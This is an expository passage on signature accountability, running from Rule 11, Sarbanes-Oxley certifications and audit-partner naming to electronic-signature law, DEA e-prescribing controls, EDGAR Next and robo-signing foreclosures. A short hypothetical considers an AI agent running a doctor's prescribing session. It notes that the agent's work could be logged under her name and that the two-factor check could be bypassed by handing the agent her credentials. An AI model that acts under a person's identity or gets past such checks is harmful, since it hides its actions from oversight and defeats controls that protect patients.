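Two years earlier, in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Court had held that the rule let a judge penalize only the lawyer who signed a paper, not the lawyer's firm, because it was meant to impress on the signer a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" for the paper. A lawyer could rely on a colleague's research but was still responsible if it was wrong. American audit reports at the time, by contrast, carried the firm's name, and an investor would often not have known which partner was responsible.

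The 1983 rule led to thousands of reported decisions in ten years. Lawyers complained that opponents used it as a weapon, and that the threat of fees discouraged novel claims, particularly in civil rights cases. The 1993 amendments, which still form the core of the rule, made it much milder:

- An opponent who wants a penalty must first serve the motion on the lawyer and wait 21 days. If the lawyer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the opponent can't file the motion.
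- The judge may impose a penalty but no longer has to. It must be no larger than needed to deter similar conduct, and any money usually goes to the court.
- A lawyer may allege something without evidence if they say so specifically and will probably find evidence with further investigation.
- The law firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations, which reversed the result in *Pavelic*.

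The amendments also extended the lawyer's duty beyond signing. A lawyer who learns that a claim is baseless may not keep arguing for it, even if the claim looked sound when they filed it.

Justice Antonin Scalia, who had written the *Pavelic* opinion, objected that the changes would make the rule "toothless." The 21-day period lets a careless lawyer leave the checking to the other side and withdraw whatever the other side catches. But it also gets bad claims out of court quickly, without further litigation over who should pay the costs. A judge can still act without a motion from the opponent, and then the 21-day period does not apply. Judges have used this power against lawyers who filed citations invented by AI. The House of Representatives passed bills in 2013, 2015 and 2017 to make penalties mandatory again, but none became law.

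### Company officers' certifications

From 1980, the SEC required a company's chief executive, its finance and accounting chiefs and most of its directors to sign the annual report. The signatures came with no detailed statement of what each signer had done. When large accounting frauds were exposed in 2001 and 2002, several chief executives said they had not known what was in their companies' books. Two sections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made that excuse harder to use.

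Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer each to certify every annual and quarterly report. The SEC prescribes the wording, and officers may not soften it. Each officer states that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on my knowledge," it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission and presents the company's finances fairly. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls (the procedures that keep its records accurate) and state that they have evaluated them. They certify that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud, however small, by managers or others with a significant role in them.

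Section 906 requires another, shorter certification under the criminal code. The officers state that the report fully complies with the securities law and fairly presents the company's condition and results. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the officer acts willfully, the limits rise to $5 million and 20 years. Courts have had few chances to settle how a willful false certification differs from a knowing one.

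Prosecutors have rarely used Section 906. Their best-known case was against Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of HealthSouth, an Alabama hospital company that had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. In 2003, he became the first head of a large company charged under the section. Five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to crimes connected to the fraud, and several testified against him. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him. In 2005, the jury acquitted him on every count.

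The verdict points to a weakness in the certification as a criminal law. To convict, prosecutors must prove that the officer knew the report was false. If they can prove that, they can usually also prove securities fraud or wire fraud, which carry sentences at least as long, so the certification charge adds little to their case. The small number of prosecutions is therefore a poor measure of how many certifications are false.

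The SEC has used the Section 302 certification more often, in civil suits, but the law on those suits also took years to settle. In *SEC v. Jensen*, a trial judge held that the agency could not sue officers under its certification rule merely for signing a false certification. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2016, 14 years after the act, and held that a requirement to certify includes a requirement to be truthful.

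The certification probably had more effect on office routine. Many companies now ask division heads and controllers to sign internal certifications, which the chief executive relies on when signing the public one. These can expose problems, since a controller who doubts a figure must either speak up or sign a false statement. They can also let everyone in the chain assume that someone further down has checked, much as the engineers, fabricator and detailer did with the Hyatt walkways.

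### Naming the audit partner

By 2002, American lawyers and chief executives had to sign in their own names, but audit partners did not. A Treasury advisory committee recommended in 2008 that partners sign their reports, and the PCAOB asked for comments on the idea in 2009. Many audit firms objected, partly because of Section 11, which Congress wrote to make accountants answerable. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016) explains that if an audit report named the partner, and the company included that report in a registration statement, the company might need the partner's written consent and investors might be able to sue the partner personally.

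As a compromise, the PCAOB has required firms since January 31, 2017 to name the engagement partner on a separate document, Form AP, which the public can search online. The firm must normally file it within 35 days after the audit report first appears in an SEC filing, or within ten days if that filing is a registration statement. The form also names other accounting firms that did at least 5% of the work. Investors had generally preferred a signature, or at least a name in the report itself, and accepted the form as second best. The engagement partner doesn't have to sign the form either, because any authorized partner or officer of the firm can sign it by typing their name.

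Supporters of naming partners argued that a partner whose name is public might work more carefully, and that investors could look up the partner's record. Audit firms replied that an audit is a team's work and that partners already faced internal reviews, inspections and lawsuits. Researchers have tested both claims, but they can't observe audit quality directly, so they rely on substitutes. A common one is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that it has recorded but not yet received or paid in cash, such as unpaid customer bills. Researchers estimate a normal level from the company's sales and assets, and treat a large gap as a sign that managers may have manipulated profits and the auditor let them.

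The British signature rule produced the most favorable results. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared UK companies before the rule and in its first year. Abnormal accruals fell significantly, and fewer companies reported profits that just reached a target. Auditors qualified more of their reports, and reported earnings became more informative to investors. Audit fees also rose significantly, possibly because partners demanded more work before they signed.

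Britain introduced the signature during a financial crisis. For a company whose financial year matched the calendar year, the first signed report covered 2009, when the country was in a deep recession. A recession can change all of these measures even if auditors behave as before. Sales fall and companies write down assets, which disturbs accruals. Companies with heavy losses can't manipulate their accounts enough to show a small profit, so fewer of them narrowly meet a target. Auditors find more reasons to qualify their reports and may charge risky clients more.

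Carcello and Li therefore also compared the British companies with similar ones in the United States and other European countries. This method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group under the new rule:

Estimated effect = (UK after − UK before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

If, for example, abnormal accruals fell from 8% of assets to 6% in Britain and from 8% to 6.5% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be half a point, the difference between the two falls. Carcello and Li's results generally still favored the signature after this comparison. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, compared British companies with those in France, Germany and the Netherlands, which had already required signatures for at least two years. Relative to these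 companies, British companies attracted more financial analysts, whose forecasts became more accurate and closer to one another.

The subtraction removes the effects of a crisis only if the crisis would have changed both groups equally, but some shocks, such as the steep fall in the pound, hit Britain harder. It also can't separate the effect of the signature from that of other British laws that came into force at the same time. The Companies Act 2006 also made it a crime for an auditor knowingly or recklessly to give a misleading report, so partners may have become more careful because they feared prosecution rather than because they had to sign their names.

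A later British reform shows how the choice of comparison group can matter. In 2013 the UK began to require longer reports from auditors and audit committees, but only for companies with a premium listing in London. *Impact of Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes on Audit Quality* (Reid, Carcello and colleagues, 2015) could therefore compare them with companies on London's junior market as well as American ones. Abnormal accruals fell by 0.019, against an average of 0.068, and the improvement appeared in both comparisons. Audit fees rose relative to the American companies, but not significantly relative to the junior market, and they had already been rising at a similar rate the year before. With only American companies for comparison, the researchers might have attributed the rise in fees to the reform when it was happening anyway. The rise in fees after the signature rule could also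 have been happening anyway.

Studies elsewhere have mostly found smaller effects. Blay and colleagues (2014) found that the Dutch signature mandate had no effect on audit quality. The evidence on the American Form AP conflicts. Dao, Xu and Liu (2019), in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, found that after the form was introduced, abnormal accruals fell and auditors became more likely to detect serious weaknesses in a company's controls. Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found no significant change in the vast majority of their measures. They suggested that US partners already faced so much pressure from lawsuits and inspectors that naming them publicly added little, or that a name on a separate form was too remote to affect a partner's sense of responsibility.

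Researchers could test both explanations in Canada because different companies came under different requirements over ten years. From December 2008, Quebec auditors had to put the partner's permit number on their reports. Canadian companies also listed in the United States later came under Form AP, and eventually the remaining companies' audit reports had to name the partner. Bédard and colleagues compared companies under each of the three requirements with Canadian companies not yet subject to it. They also ran a fourth test, which followed the permit-number requirement over a longer period. Each test used eight measures of audit quality.

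Only three of the 32 results were statistically significant, though all three pointed to better audits. Even if naming had no effect, one or two results would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Both of Cunningham and colleagues' explanations look weaker, because naming the partner in the report, like the indirect methods, produced no broad improvement, and Canadian auditors face less pressure from lawsuits and inspectors than American ones. The Canadian comparison is imperfect, since the 2008 crash in oil prices hit Alberta much harder than Quebec. But it avoids most of the differences in law between countries and deserves more weight than the early British results. Naming partners probably has a small effect on audit quality, if it has any.

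Requiring an audit partner's name or signature could even make some audits worse. Dao and colleagues cite an experiment by Cianci and colleagues (2017) in which partners subject to such a rule made judgments about asset write-downs that were more favorable to the client's reported profits. The PCAOB had considered a similar risk, that a partner might avoid challenging a client's doubtful accounting to protect their own reputation. If the partner makes the client correct its accounts, the public may associate the partner's name with the correction.

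Partners' names may still be useful to investors even if disclosing them doesn't change how partners work. A Swedish study by Knechel and colleagues (2015), reviewed in the SEC notice, found that partners who made reporting errors tended to repeat them. In Taiwan, when one of a partner's clients had recently corrected its accounts, the partner's other clients were more likely to have errors in theirs. Investors who knew the partner's name could have been more cautious about those companies. The accounting scholar William Kinney objected that much of the Swedish evidence came from private companies, and that firms may give their riskiest clients to their best partners. A skilled partner could then have a worse record than a mediocre one with easy clients. PCAOB inspectors were already using partners' histories to choose which audits to examine before Form AP existed, and they can ask the firm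 why it chose a particular partner.

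## Electronic signatures, from 1997

Drug makers must keep signed records of how they produce and test each batch of medicine. By the early 1990s many of them wanted to keep those records on computers, but federal rules were written for ink on paper. In March 1997 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a regulation, 21 CFR Part 11, that accepts an electronic signature as equivalent to a handwritten one if the system behind it meets the conditions in the government's online text, eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997).

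Part 11 requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. In this respect it is stricter than the practice on paper, where initials in the margin could have meant any of these.

A company must verify a person's identity before giving them an electronic signature. Signing takes at least two components, usually a user name and a password, unless the system uses biometrics such as fingerprints. Someone who signs several records in one sitting enters both components for the first record and only one for the rest, so a manager could approve fifty batch records by entering her user name once and her password fifty times. The system must also keep a time-stamped log of every change to a record.

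A company that uses electronic signatures must certify to the FDA that it intends them to be binding, and someone must still sign that certification by hand. Since 2023 the company may send the signed certification electronically.

### Intent instead of ink

Part 11 applies only to records that the FDA requires. Two broader laws soon followed. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, now called the Uniform Law Commission. Every state has adopted it except New York, which has a similar law of its own. Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) in June 2000. It covers transactions in interstate and foreign commerce and lets a state substitute its own rules by adopting UETA in its standard form.

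The two laws define an electronic signature, in nearly the same words, as an electronic "sound, symbol, or process" that goes with a record and that a person makes or adopts "with the intent to sign the record." The definition requires no particular technology and no proof of identity. According to the UETA's official comments, a name at the end of an email, a voice on an answering machine, or a click on "I agree" can be a signature. None of these is a signature without the intent to sign, and a person who uses a cryptographic key only to log in to a system has not signed anything.

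If someone denies signing, the other side must prove that the signature was that person's act, and may use any evidence to do so. A password or encryption key may help persuade a court, but the UETA doesn't presume that a password's owner typed it.

The UETA also covers signatures that a machine produces. The comments give the example of a computer programmed to order goods when its owner's stock runs low. The order goes out under the owner's name, and both the order and the signature are legally the owner's, even if no human looked at them. The drafters wanted to prevent anyone from attributing a signature to the machine instead of the person operating or programming it, and they wrote that the necessary intent comes from programming and using the machine. They also predicted that artificial intelligence might one day let such programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically," and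 left it to the courts to adapt the definition. E-SIGN similarly accepts a contract made by software if the software's action is legally attributable to the person it binds.

These provisions work well for a warehouse but were never meant to set rules for who may design a bridge. E-SIGN, as printed in the U.S. Code (2011), removes requirements that a record be on paper or signed in ink, and leaves other legal duties unchanged. If a state reserves structural drawings for licensed engineers, a drawing still needs a licensed engineer's signature, and that engineer must still have had responsible charge of the work.

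If an engineer sets up a program to add her electronic signature to every drawing that passes an automated check, the signatures would probably be hers under the UETA, because she programmed the computer to sign for her. But she would be breaking the licensing rules, because she would not have had responsible charge of those drawings. The electronic signature laws therefore make rubber-stamping easier and leave licensing boards to forbid it.

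Notaries kept their duties too. Both laws let a notary sign electronically without a physical stamp. But in the UETA's example of a notarized land sale contract, the notary "must appear in the room with the Buyer" and check the buyer's identity. States later passed separate laws to let notaries do this by video.

### What the laws leave out

Both laws exclude wills and most of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of model rules on business dealings, but they cover the Code's rules on the sale and lease of goods. The UETA's drafters considered excluding real estate too but found no good reason to, since a deed can bind the buyer and seller even if no one files it with the county.

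E-SIGN has a longer list of exceptions:

- adoption, divorce and other matters of family law;
- court orders, notices and official court papers;
- notices that a utility is cutting off water, heat or power;
- notices of default, foreclosure or eviction that concern a person's main home;
- notices that an insurer is canceling health or life insurance;
- recalls of products that endanger health or safety;
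- papers that must travel with hazardous materials.

Several of E-SIGN's exceptions protect people who could lose their home or their heating because they missed an email. E-SIGN doesn't make the electronic version of an excepted document valid, but another law may. Nevada, for example, has allowed electronic wills since 2001. In federal court, a lawyer now signs a paper by filing it through their own electronic account with their name in the signature block, and must first make the same reasonable inquiry that was required on paper.

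### How a digital signature works

A typed name is easy to copy, and anyone can edit the document above it. A digital signature, which uses cryptography, makes both kinds of forgery much harder. If an engineer signs a file of drawings this way, the process has four steps:

1. Her computer runs the file through a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. Changing one digit in the size of a beam produces a completely different hash.
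2. The computer combines the hash with her private key, a secret number, to calculate the signature.
3. A certification authority, an organization that checks identities, has issued her a certificate. It links her name to a public key, a number that matches the private key and that anyone may know.
4. The permit office's computer calculates the hash of the file it received. It then uses the public key to recover the original hash from the signature, and compares the two. It also checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts and that nobody has revoked it.

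RSA, a widely used method, does the calculations with remainders. If h is the hash, d the private key, and e and n together the public key, then:

Signature: s = hᵈ mod n

Verification: h = sᵉ mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. With n = 33, d = 7 and e = 3, a file whose hash is 4 has the signature 16, the remainder when 4⁷, or 16,384, is divided by 33. To check it, the permit office divides 16³, or 4,096, by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the file's hash. If someone had altered the file and its hash were now 5, the two would not match. Anyone could work out the private key in this example, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11. Real systems use values of n with more than 600 digits, which are far harder to factor.

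A match is good evidence that the file has not changed since someone signed it with the engineer's private key. It is not evidence that she read the file, and it does not prove that she signed it herself. An assistant who had borrowed her security device and password would produce the same signature, as would a program running on her computer. Malicious software could also show her one drawing and sign another.

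Part 11 defines a digital signature as one that lets people verify the signer's identity, but the mathematics verifies only the key. Regulators try to make up for this with rules on how people use their keys. When pharmacies and others order the most tightly controlled drugs electronically, for example, only the certificate's holder may use the private key, according to eCFR's *Requirements for storing and using a private key for digitally signing orders*. A holder who lends out the key breaks the law, but signatures made with it will still verify.

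### Three tiers in the European Union

American law mostly lets people choose how secure a signature should be. The EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation instead sorts electronic signatures into three tiers.

| Tier | What it requires | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Any electronic data that a person uses to sign, such as a typed name | A court may not reject it merely because it is electronic |
| Advanced | A method that identifies the signer, that the signer alone can control with a high level of confidence, and that reveals later changes to the document | The same, though it is usually stronger evidence |
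| Qualified | An advanced signature that also uses a certified device and a certificate from a provider under government supervision | Equal to a handwritten signature in every member state |

As in the United States, these rules concern form. National law still decides which documents need a signature and who must provide it.

Under eIDAS, only a human can sign. Companies and other organizations use an electronic seal, which is unrelated to an engineer's seal. It shows that a document came from the organization and that nobody has changed it since. With a qualified seal, courts presume both are true unless someone proves otherwise. A signature must be under the signer's sole control, but a seal need only be under the organization's control, so a university's server could seal thousands of diplomas overnight.

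The EU therefore has a separate legal category for documents that a machine issues on an organization's behalf. A European hospital could let software seal its test reports without suggesting that a doctor had read each one. Where the law requires a doctor's own signature, the hospital's seal would not be enough. The distinction between the two is less clear in American law, because the UETA counts a corporation as a "person" who can sign.

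Qualified signatures have been awkward to obtain, and the EU hopes to make them more common through identity wallets, which are phone apps that let people prove who they are. The amended regulation came into force on May 20, 2024, and obliges each member state to offer at least one wallet to its citizens, residents and businesses, according to the European Commission's *New round of EU Digital Identity Wallet implementing regulations adopted*. Wallets must let individuals make qualified signatures for free, though states may limit this to non-professional use. The law firm Kennedys' guide *The European Digital Identity Framework* notes that wallets can also store proof of professional qualifications. That could help because ordinary certificates may confirm a signer's name without showing whether she is licensed.

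Member states have until late December 2026 to launch their wallets, 24 months after the first detailed rules took effect on December 24, 2024, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* from RIA, Estonia's information system authority. Many countries looked likely to miss the deadline. The EU's cybersecurity agency wrote that no wallet had been deployed or certified in early 2026, and the Commission doubted that every state would launch on time, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. A 2026 document from the Council of the EU was more optimistic, reporting significant progress and saying that all member states were developing wallets. Months earlier, Biometric Update's *Will the EUDI Wallet be ready in 2026* had reported that Bulgaria had not begun work on a state wallet,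 and that experts expected some countries to offer only a basic version at first.

### Electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs

The DEA has one of the strictest signing systems in American law. Since 2010 it has let prescribers send prescriptions for controlled drugs electronically, under the rules in eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010). The prescriber has the same medical duties as on paper, but the rules add safeguards against someone else signing in her name.

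**Identity proofing.** A prescriber in private practice must first prove her identity to an approved outside organization, which issues her signing credential through two separate channels, such as email and post. A hospital may check its own prescribers, but it must compare each person's face with a government photo ID and confirm that their state license is current, along with their DEA registration if they need their own.

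A prescriber who has passed the identity check still can't sign until others give her access in the prescribing program. At a private practice, one designated person enters her permission and a second, who must hold a DEA registration, approves it with their own credential, so a corrupt office manager can't create a fake prescriber alone. In a hospital, two people approve the list of prescribers, and two people from a separate department enter it.

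**Signing.** As on paper, an assistant may fill in the prescription. The program must then show the prescriber the required details, and she must mark each prescription as ready. While all this is still on the screen, she proves her identity with two of three factors: something she knows, such as a password; a physical trait, such as a fingerprint; or a device separate from the computer. A fingerprint reader must not accept the wrong person more than once in a thousand attempts. Completing this check is her legal signature, and the program displays a notice to that effect.

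A doctor may sign several prescriptions at once only if they are for the same patient. A doctor prescribing for thirty patients must therefore complete the two-factor check at least thirty times, whereas Part 11 would let her enter just a password after the first signing.

The program digitally signs the prescription and stores a copy. Any later change to the required information cancels the prescription. The program logs each step and searches the log daily for signs of tampering. It also sends the prescriber a monthly list of everything issued in her name, but the rules don't require her to read it. If she discovers a prescription that she didn't sign, she must report it to the DEA within one business day.

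The program usually creates the digital signature with its own private key, not the doctor's. Unless the doctor has her own key and the program sends her digital signature with the prescription, the pharmacy receives only a data field indicating that she signed. Because the pharmacist has to trust the software, an outside auditor or certification body must examine it before anyone may use it.

These rules predate AI agents that can operate a computer, but they are a useful test of what such an agent could do. Suppose a doctor logs in to her prescribing program and leaves an agent in control of the session.

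| Step | Could the agent complete it? |
|---|---|
| Obtain a signing credential | No. An outside organization or the hospital must check the doctor's identity |
| Give a new prescriber permission to sign | No. A second person must approve the change with their own credential |
| Fill in the patient, drug and dose | Yes |
| Mark the prescription as ready | Technically yes, since it takes only a click, but the rules reserve this step for the doctor |
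| Pass the two-factor check | No, unless it also has both factors. It might know her password, but it would still need her fingerprint or her separate device |
| Digitally sign, store and send the prescription | The program does this automatically once the doctor passes the check |
| Create the log entries | The program does this too, probably under the doctor's name, so the log might not reveal that the agent did the work |

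The two-factor check is thus the main barrier. A doctor could get around it by giving the agent her password and access to the device that generates her codes. That would break the rules, and the DEA could suspend or revoke her registration. She could also let the agent do everything else and touch her fingerprint reader whenever prompted. The prescription would be on the screen each time, as the rules require, but the program can't detect whether she looked at it, so the system is much better at establishing that she was present than that she exercised any judgment.

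### Company filings and automated submission

The SEC's online filing system, EDGAR, long had much weaker controls. According to the SEC fact sheet *Final Rule and Form Amendments*, each company had one set of access codes, which any number of employees and outside agents could share, and the system did not require a second authentication factor. The SEC could tell which company's codes someone had used but not who that person was.

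In September 2024 the SEC adopted a replacement called EDGAR Next. Everyone who files for a company now needs the company's authorization and a personal account with Login.gov, the federal government's login service, and must pass a multifactor check. Companies had to comply by September 15, 2025 (SEC, *Keep Filing*, 2025). Existing filers could enroll without submitting a notarized document. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *SEC's EDGAR The Next Chapter* (2024), describes individual accountability as one purpose of the change.

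EDGAR Next also lets a company's software submit filings directly, through an application programming interface. The software needs two tokens, long codes that work like passwords. One belongs to the company and the other to an authorized person, according to *Using the Filing Manager for SEC Disclosures*, a help page from the software vendor FundApps. The company's token lasts a year and the personal one 30 days, and someone must log in to replace them, according to *Generate API Tokens*, from another vendor, insightsoftware.

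A program with both tokens could therefore file for up to a month without anyone logging in, and each filing would count as submitted by the person whose token it used. The SEC requires a human to act about once a month, while the DEA requires one to act for every patient. The difference is reasonable because submitting a report isn't the same as signing it. The chief executive and chief financial officer must still sign their certifications, by hand or electronically, before the report is filed, and the company must keep the signed pages for five years. An officer who wants to sign electronically must first sign a paper by hand, agreeing that the electronic signature is just as binding. The FDA requires much the same of drug companies.

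### Whether the form of a signature affects honesty

All these laws are based on the assumption that an electronic signature can mean as much as one on paper. Psychologists have tested whether the way people sign changes how honest they are, but their best-known result turned out to be false.

In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. In one laboratory experiment, 101 people solved number puzzles for money and reported their own scores. Of those who signed at the top, 37% exaggerated, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In a larger study, customers of a car insurer who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom, which could have raised their premiums. The researchers suggested that an early signature makes people think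 about honesty before they have a chance to lie. Government agencies began moving the signature line on their forms.

The same five researchers and two others later tried to repeat the finding. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, describe five experiments on the same idea, with 4,559 participants, and a large repeat of the original puzzle experiment. None found that signing first made people more honest. In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data from the car insurer. The journal retracted the 2012 paper on September 13, according to one of its authors, Mazar (2023), in *Living #100*.

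In work published in 2015, Eileen Chou of the University of Virginia compared the honesty of people who signed by hand with that of people who signed electronically, by ticking a box, typing their name or entering one of several kinds of PIN. Most of the electronic methods produced less honesty than a handwritten signature, but a PIN with personal meaning, such as one that participants had chosen themselves, worked almost as well. If that is right, the physical act of writing matters less than whether people feel that the signature is their own.

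Chou's results deserve some caution after such a similar finding failed, and they would be more convincing if other researchers had repeated them on a large scale. Other laboratory studies have found that an explicit promise to be honest reduces cheating compared with no promise, so the words above the signature may matter more than its method or position. Experiments like these also measure whether people lie when they know the truth, but a doctor or engineer who signs a document without reading it often doesn't know whether it is true. A more solemn way of signing would help only if it made her check.

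## Signing in bulk without review, 2004 to 2025

Jeffrey Stephan joined the mortgage company GMAC in 2004, and by 2008 he led the team that handled its foreclosure papers. In December 2009, a homeowner's lawyer in Florida questioned him under oath, and he estimated that his team brought him about 10,000 documents a month to sign (*Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan*, Palm Beach County Circuit Court, 2009). He assumed that the team had checked them, but it did not compare the information with GMAC's records because it relied on the outside lawyers who had drafted the documents.

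Many of the documents were affidavits, written statements that a person swears to before a notary, who adds a jurat. In 23 states, lenders generally had to go to court to foreclose. An employee would swear in an affidavit that the lender held the mortgage and that the borrower had fallen behind on payments. Judges routinely decided these cases from written filings, without a trial, so a family could lose its home because of an affidavit signed by someone who had never opened its loan file.

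This practice became known as robo-signing. The inspector general of the federal housing department (HUD) defined it as signing documents automatically "without a due diligence review or verification of the facts."

### Foreclosure affidavits

In June 2010 Thomas Cox, who represented a Maine homeowner named Nicole Bradbury, asked Stephan how he handled each document. According to the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he was signing 6,000 to 8,000 a month, or about 400 a day. He compared the amounts owed with the figures in GMAC's computer system, and checked the borrower's name and his own authority to sign. He did not read every paragraph, and he agreed that he didn't know whether the rest of an affidavit was true. He also did not check the exhibits, although he had sworn in Bradbury's case that they included a true copy of the loan note. He did not appear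 before the notary, and he had said in Florida that notaries commonly completed their part a day after he signed.

Stephan told Cox that an affidavit for a court judgment took him five to ten minutes. His monthly volume left far less time than that:

Seconds per document = working days × hours per day × 3,600 ÷ documents

Signing 10,000 documents in a month of 21 eight-hour days left him an average of about 60 seconds for each, even if he did nothing else. At five minutes each, a day's 400 documents would have taken him 33 hours, so he can't have spent that long on most of them. The total included deeds and assignments (papers that transfer a mortgage to a new owner), which may need less checking, so he could have spent longer on some affidavits.

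Other lenders worked at a similar pace. At Wells Fargo, some employees signed up to 600 documents a day and notaries certified up to 1,000, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). The bank gave some signers the title "vice president of loan documentation" solely so that they could sign. One had worked at a pizza restaurant and another on a factory production line. In March 2008 a manager emailed signers that they would receive each day's documents by 9 a.m. and must sign them by noon. The manager suggested setting aside 30 minutes, which would have given a signer with 100 affidavits 18 seconds for each. The notaries received the documents at 12:30, after the signers had finished, so they could not have witnessed the signatures.

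One mid-level manager at Wells Fargo tried having her staff read and verify the affidavits before signing. She planned to do this for two weeks to show how many people the job required. Within days so many affidavits had piled up that senior managers noticed, told her to stop, and sent the staff back to signing without reading. Her trial is strong evidence that the bank could not have kept up its pace if its signers had verified the affidavits as they swore they had.

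Bank of America employees signed about 809,000 foreclosure documents in two years, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). Managers judged employees partly on volume and expected some to process as many as 50 documents an hour, as reported in National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans*. The bank's quality control staff testified that they mainly checked whether the name and title stamps were straight and legible. Workers in India verified the amounts owed, but none of the employees who testified could explain how.

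DocX, a company that prepared mortgage papers for lenders, forged signatures. Its president, Lorraine Brown, admitted in 2012 that she had arranged for unauthorized employees to sign the names of colleagues whom the lenders had authorized. According to the Justice Department's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Admits Role*, notaries certified these signatures as genuine, and DocX tested new employees on how well they could imitate a signature. One of the names was Linda Green, who appeared on documents as a vice president of at least 14 banks and mortgage companies. Her co-workers earned $10 an hour to sign her name, according to a news story reposted on the blog justiceleague00 (2011). Unlike Stephan's signature, the forged ones did not identify the person who had failed to check the document.

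The table gives the most time each signer could have spent per document in an eight-hour day with no other work.

| Signer | Documents | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Stephan at GMAC, 2009 | 10,000 a month | 60 seconds |
| Stephan at GMAC, June 2010 | 400 a day | 72 seconds |
| A manager at Bank of America, summer 2010 | 8,800 a month | 69 seconds |
| The fastest signers at Wells Fargo | 600 a day | 48 seconds |
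| The fastest notaries at Wells Fargo | 1,000 a day | 29 seconds |
| A temporary worker at DocX | "Thousands" a day, taken here as 2,000 | 14 seconds |

### Discovery and penalties

Stephan's testimony in Florida did not change how GMAC worked. Six months later he told Cox that he was still doing his job the same way as in August 2009. His second account drew much more attention. In September 2010 GMAC, by then renamed Ally, suspended evictions in the 23 states, and Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase soon halted foreclosures there too. A single employee's deposition may have brought the problem to light, according to American Banker's *GMAC's Woes Put Foreclosure Bungles Back in Spotlight*.

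The forgeries at DocX came out after Lynn Szymoniak, a Florida homeowner, researched the papers in her own foreclosure. The office that recorded such documents in her county could not have stopped the forgeries. Its spokeswoman said the clerk had no legal authority to question whether a signature was valid.

GMAC called its failure a procedural error and said it believed the affidavits were factually accurate, according to National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*. Most of the borrowers probably had missed payments, but the amount owed matters too. HUD's inspectors checked the arithmetic in seven of Bank of America's affidavits and found inconsistent daily interest and discrepancies in the totals. The news outlet ProPublica reported that homeowners rarely contested foreclosures, so courts seldom had reason to check the affidavits. GMAC also kept using assignments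 that Stephan had signed, arguing that an assignment needs only an authorized signer, not one who knows the facts. That distinction is reasonable because an assignment transfers a mortgage, but it doesn't excuse the affidavits, which are evidence.

In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures, agreed to the $25 billion National Mortgage Settlement with the federal government and 49 state attorneys general. The Justice Department's *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court* divides this into $20 billion of relief for homeowners, such as reduced loans, and $5 billion in cash. About $1.5 billion of the cash was for people who lost their homes between 2008 and 2011. The $25 billion covered lost paperwork and other abuses as well as false signatures.

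The settlement required signers to review reliable evidence and have personal knowledge of what they swore to, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012). Signers had already been swearing that they did both, so the useful additions were training, an independent monitor, and penalties of up to $1 million for a violation and $5 million for some repeat violations. These gave the companies a reason to allow signers time to read what they signed.

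Individual signers faced different consequences. Stephan moved to another unit and still worked at GMAC when ProPublica wrote about him. Brown received five years in federal prison and a $15,000 fine for a scheme that produced more than a million false documents, according to the Justice Department's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Sentenced to Five Years*. Michigan separately sentenced her to 40 months, as reported in National Mortgage News' *Former DocX President Sentenced in Florida for Robo-Signing Scam*. Brown had deceived her clients and lied to internal auditors and the FBI, while Stephan described his routine openly and believed it followed company policy.

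### Three sign-offs by one person

At the audit firm BF Borgers, staff auditors, the engagement partner and the engagement quality reviewer should each have signed off on the working papers in the audit file. Instead, the firm's owner, Benjamin Borgers, gave one staff member user names for all three roles. That person entered the three sign-offs within seconds of each other, according to Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Permanently Bans BF Borgers and Its Owner Benjamin Borgers*.

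The false sign-offs often covered work that nobody had done. The SEC (2024) found that staff, on Borgers's instructions, copied a client's old working papers, changed the dates, and presented them as the current year's. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm's substandard work went into more than 1,500 SEC filings between January 2021 and June 2023, or about 50 a month. At least three-quarters of the filings that relied on the firm contained audits or reviews that broke the PCAOB's standards.

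Like other systems that rely on passwords, the audit software recorded which user name signed off, but not who was typing. It also recorded evidence against the firm, because it showed that three sign-offs were made within seconds. Three sets of initials on paper would have given no hint that one person wrote them all that quickly.

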